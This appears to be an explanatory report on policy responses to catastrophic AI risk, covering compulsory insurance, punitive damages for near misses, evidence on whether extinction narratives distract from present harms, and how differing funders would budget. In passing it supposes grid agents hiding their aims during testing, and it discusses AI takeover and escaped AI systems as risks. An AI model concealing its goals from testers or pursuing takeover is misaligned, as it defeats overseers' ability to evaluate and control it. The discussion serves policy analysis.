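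Trout concludes that insurance can work especially well against catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the product's buyers. Unlike buyers, the neighbours of a power station can't punish a faulty product by going elsewhere. Trout recommends that governments require the major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. The requirement would rule out an insurer that belonged to a single developer and covered only that company, because it would have little independence. Trout doesn't expect the market to produce this arrangement without a mandate.

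Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or rewarded customers for ticking boxes. There is little evidence on how well most legal measures work, so Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted a panel of 24 experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*.

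### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way for liability to cover disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Courts would award *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensating the victim, when an AI system did modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. This would make the developer pay for risking a catastrophe before one happened.

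Suppose a careless release had a one-in-100-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is 80 lives, or about $1.1 billion at $14.2 million per life. Suppose the same carelessness also had a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that ended up in court. Damages of about $11 billion for that accident would give the developer an expected cost of $1.1 billion, the same as the risk it had imposed on everyone else.

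Weil would award the extra damages only where the precautions that prevent the smaller accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. A developer might therefore owe billions if its grid agents had hidden their aims during testing, but would owe only ordinary compensation if a corrupted sensor had misled them. This would focus developers' attention on the failures most relevant to a takeover.

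Nobody can show a court that the chance of extinction was one in 100 million rather than one in a billion, and the lower figure would cut the damages from $11 billion to about $1.1 billion. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. If Hugging Face had lost $10 million in the July 2026 hack, damages of $11 billion would be more than 1,000 times its losses. Weil's proposal would probably require new legislation, which could face a challenge in court. Even a smaller award would give developers some reason to prevent near misses that now cost them little.

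### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other work

Some critics think that concern about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent". They argued that a person using AI could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner, and that rules against rogue AI could give more power to the companies that asked for them. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future dangers if it won't do the hard work of addressing present ones. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive".

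Swoboda and colleagues set out this argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets their companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and executives in many industries have dominated policy by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. That example is weaker now, since he signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, a year later. But California also passed a law on companion chatbots that autumn, so it still seems able to legislate on both immediate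 and catastrophic risks. They accept that there could be some distraction, because a company might have to choose between removing bias from its training data and studying more distant dangers. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes.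 In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people in every group thought more likely than existential catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. There was no such effect in the larger third experiment.

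This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about governments and funders. A person can rate every risk highly, but an agency that hires ten specialists in superintelligence may be unable to afford ten in discrimination law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

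The experiments also compared extinction only with everyday harms, leaving out disasters such as the blackout. Both sides of the dispute could neglect such disasters, because people worried about extinction may think 5,000 deaths are too few to matter, and people worried about biased software may think a blackout caused by AI is too speculative.

People who want public support for safety work may do better to start with nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. They say that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public action.

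### Three budgets

Three funders could agree on every fact about the blackout and still spend their money differently. One ranks existential risk first, one uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and one doubts that AI could cause extinction.

| Measure | Existential risk first | Cost-benefit analysis | Sceptic about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI agents' access | Yes, above all in AI research | Yes | Yes, above all in infrastructure |
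| Incident reports and independent investigations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency plans and drills | Yes, for escaped AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Backup power and manual controls | A little | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance | Only if it also makes a takeover less likely | Yes, if insurers reduce accidents | Yes, if insurers reduce accidents |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Yes | Perhaps | No |
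| Alignment methods that must work the first time | Top priority | Some | No |
| A halt to superintelligence | Yes, if governments can enforce it | Depends on the chance of extinction | Not because of extinction |

The last entry is qualified because a sceptic could support a halt for other reasons. Lazar and colleagues didn't think preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants "god-like AI" to exist.

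All three funders would pay for the measures in the first three rows. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together members of Congress and outside experts to look for "no-regrets" actions of this kind. A government could take these actions against misuse, proliferation and loss of control without first settling how capable AI will become.

People who agree on a safety measure can still disagree about where to use it first. If a government can afford only one team of inspectors to check what AI agents have access to, the funder who ranks existential risk first would send it to an AI company, where the most capable models help build their successors. The sceptic would send it to the power utility. Cost-benefit analysis could favour either, depending on how likely a takeover is and how much the inspectors would find.

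The funders could also work against each other. Someone who fears a takeover may want only a few companies to have the most capable models, while Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on such a chokepoint. A hospital's security team might need one of those models to find the flaws in its systems before an attacker does. Giving vetted defenders supervised access would help the hospital without releasing the weights, though every additional user makes a leak or misuse a little more likely.
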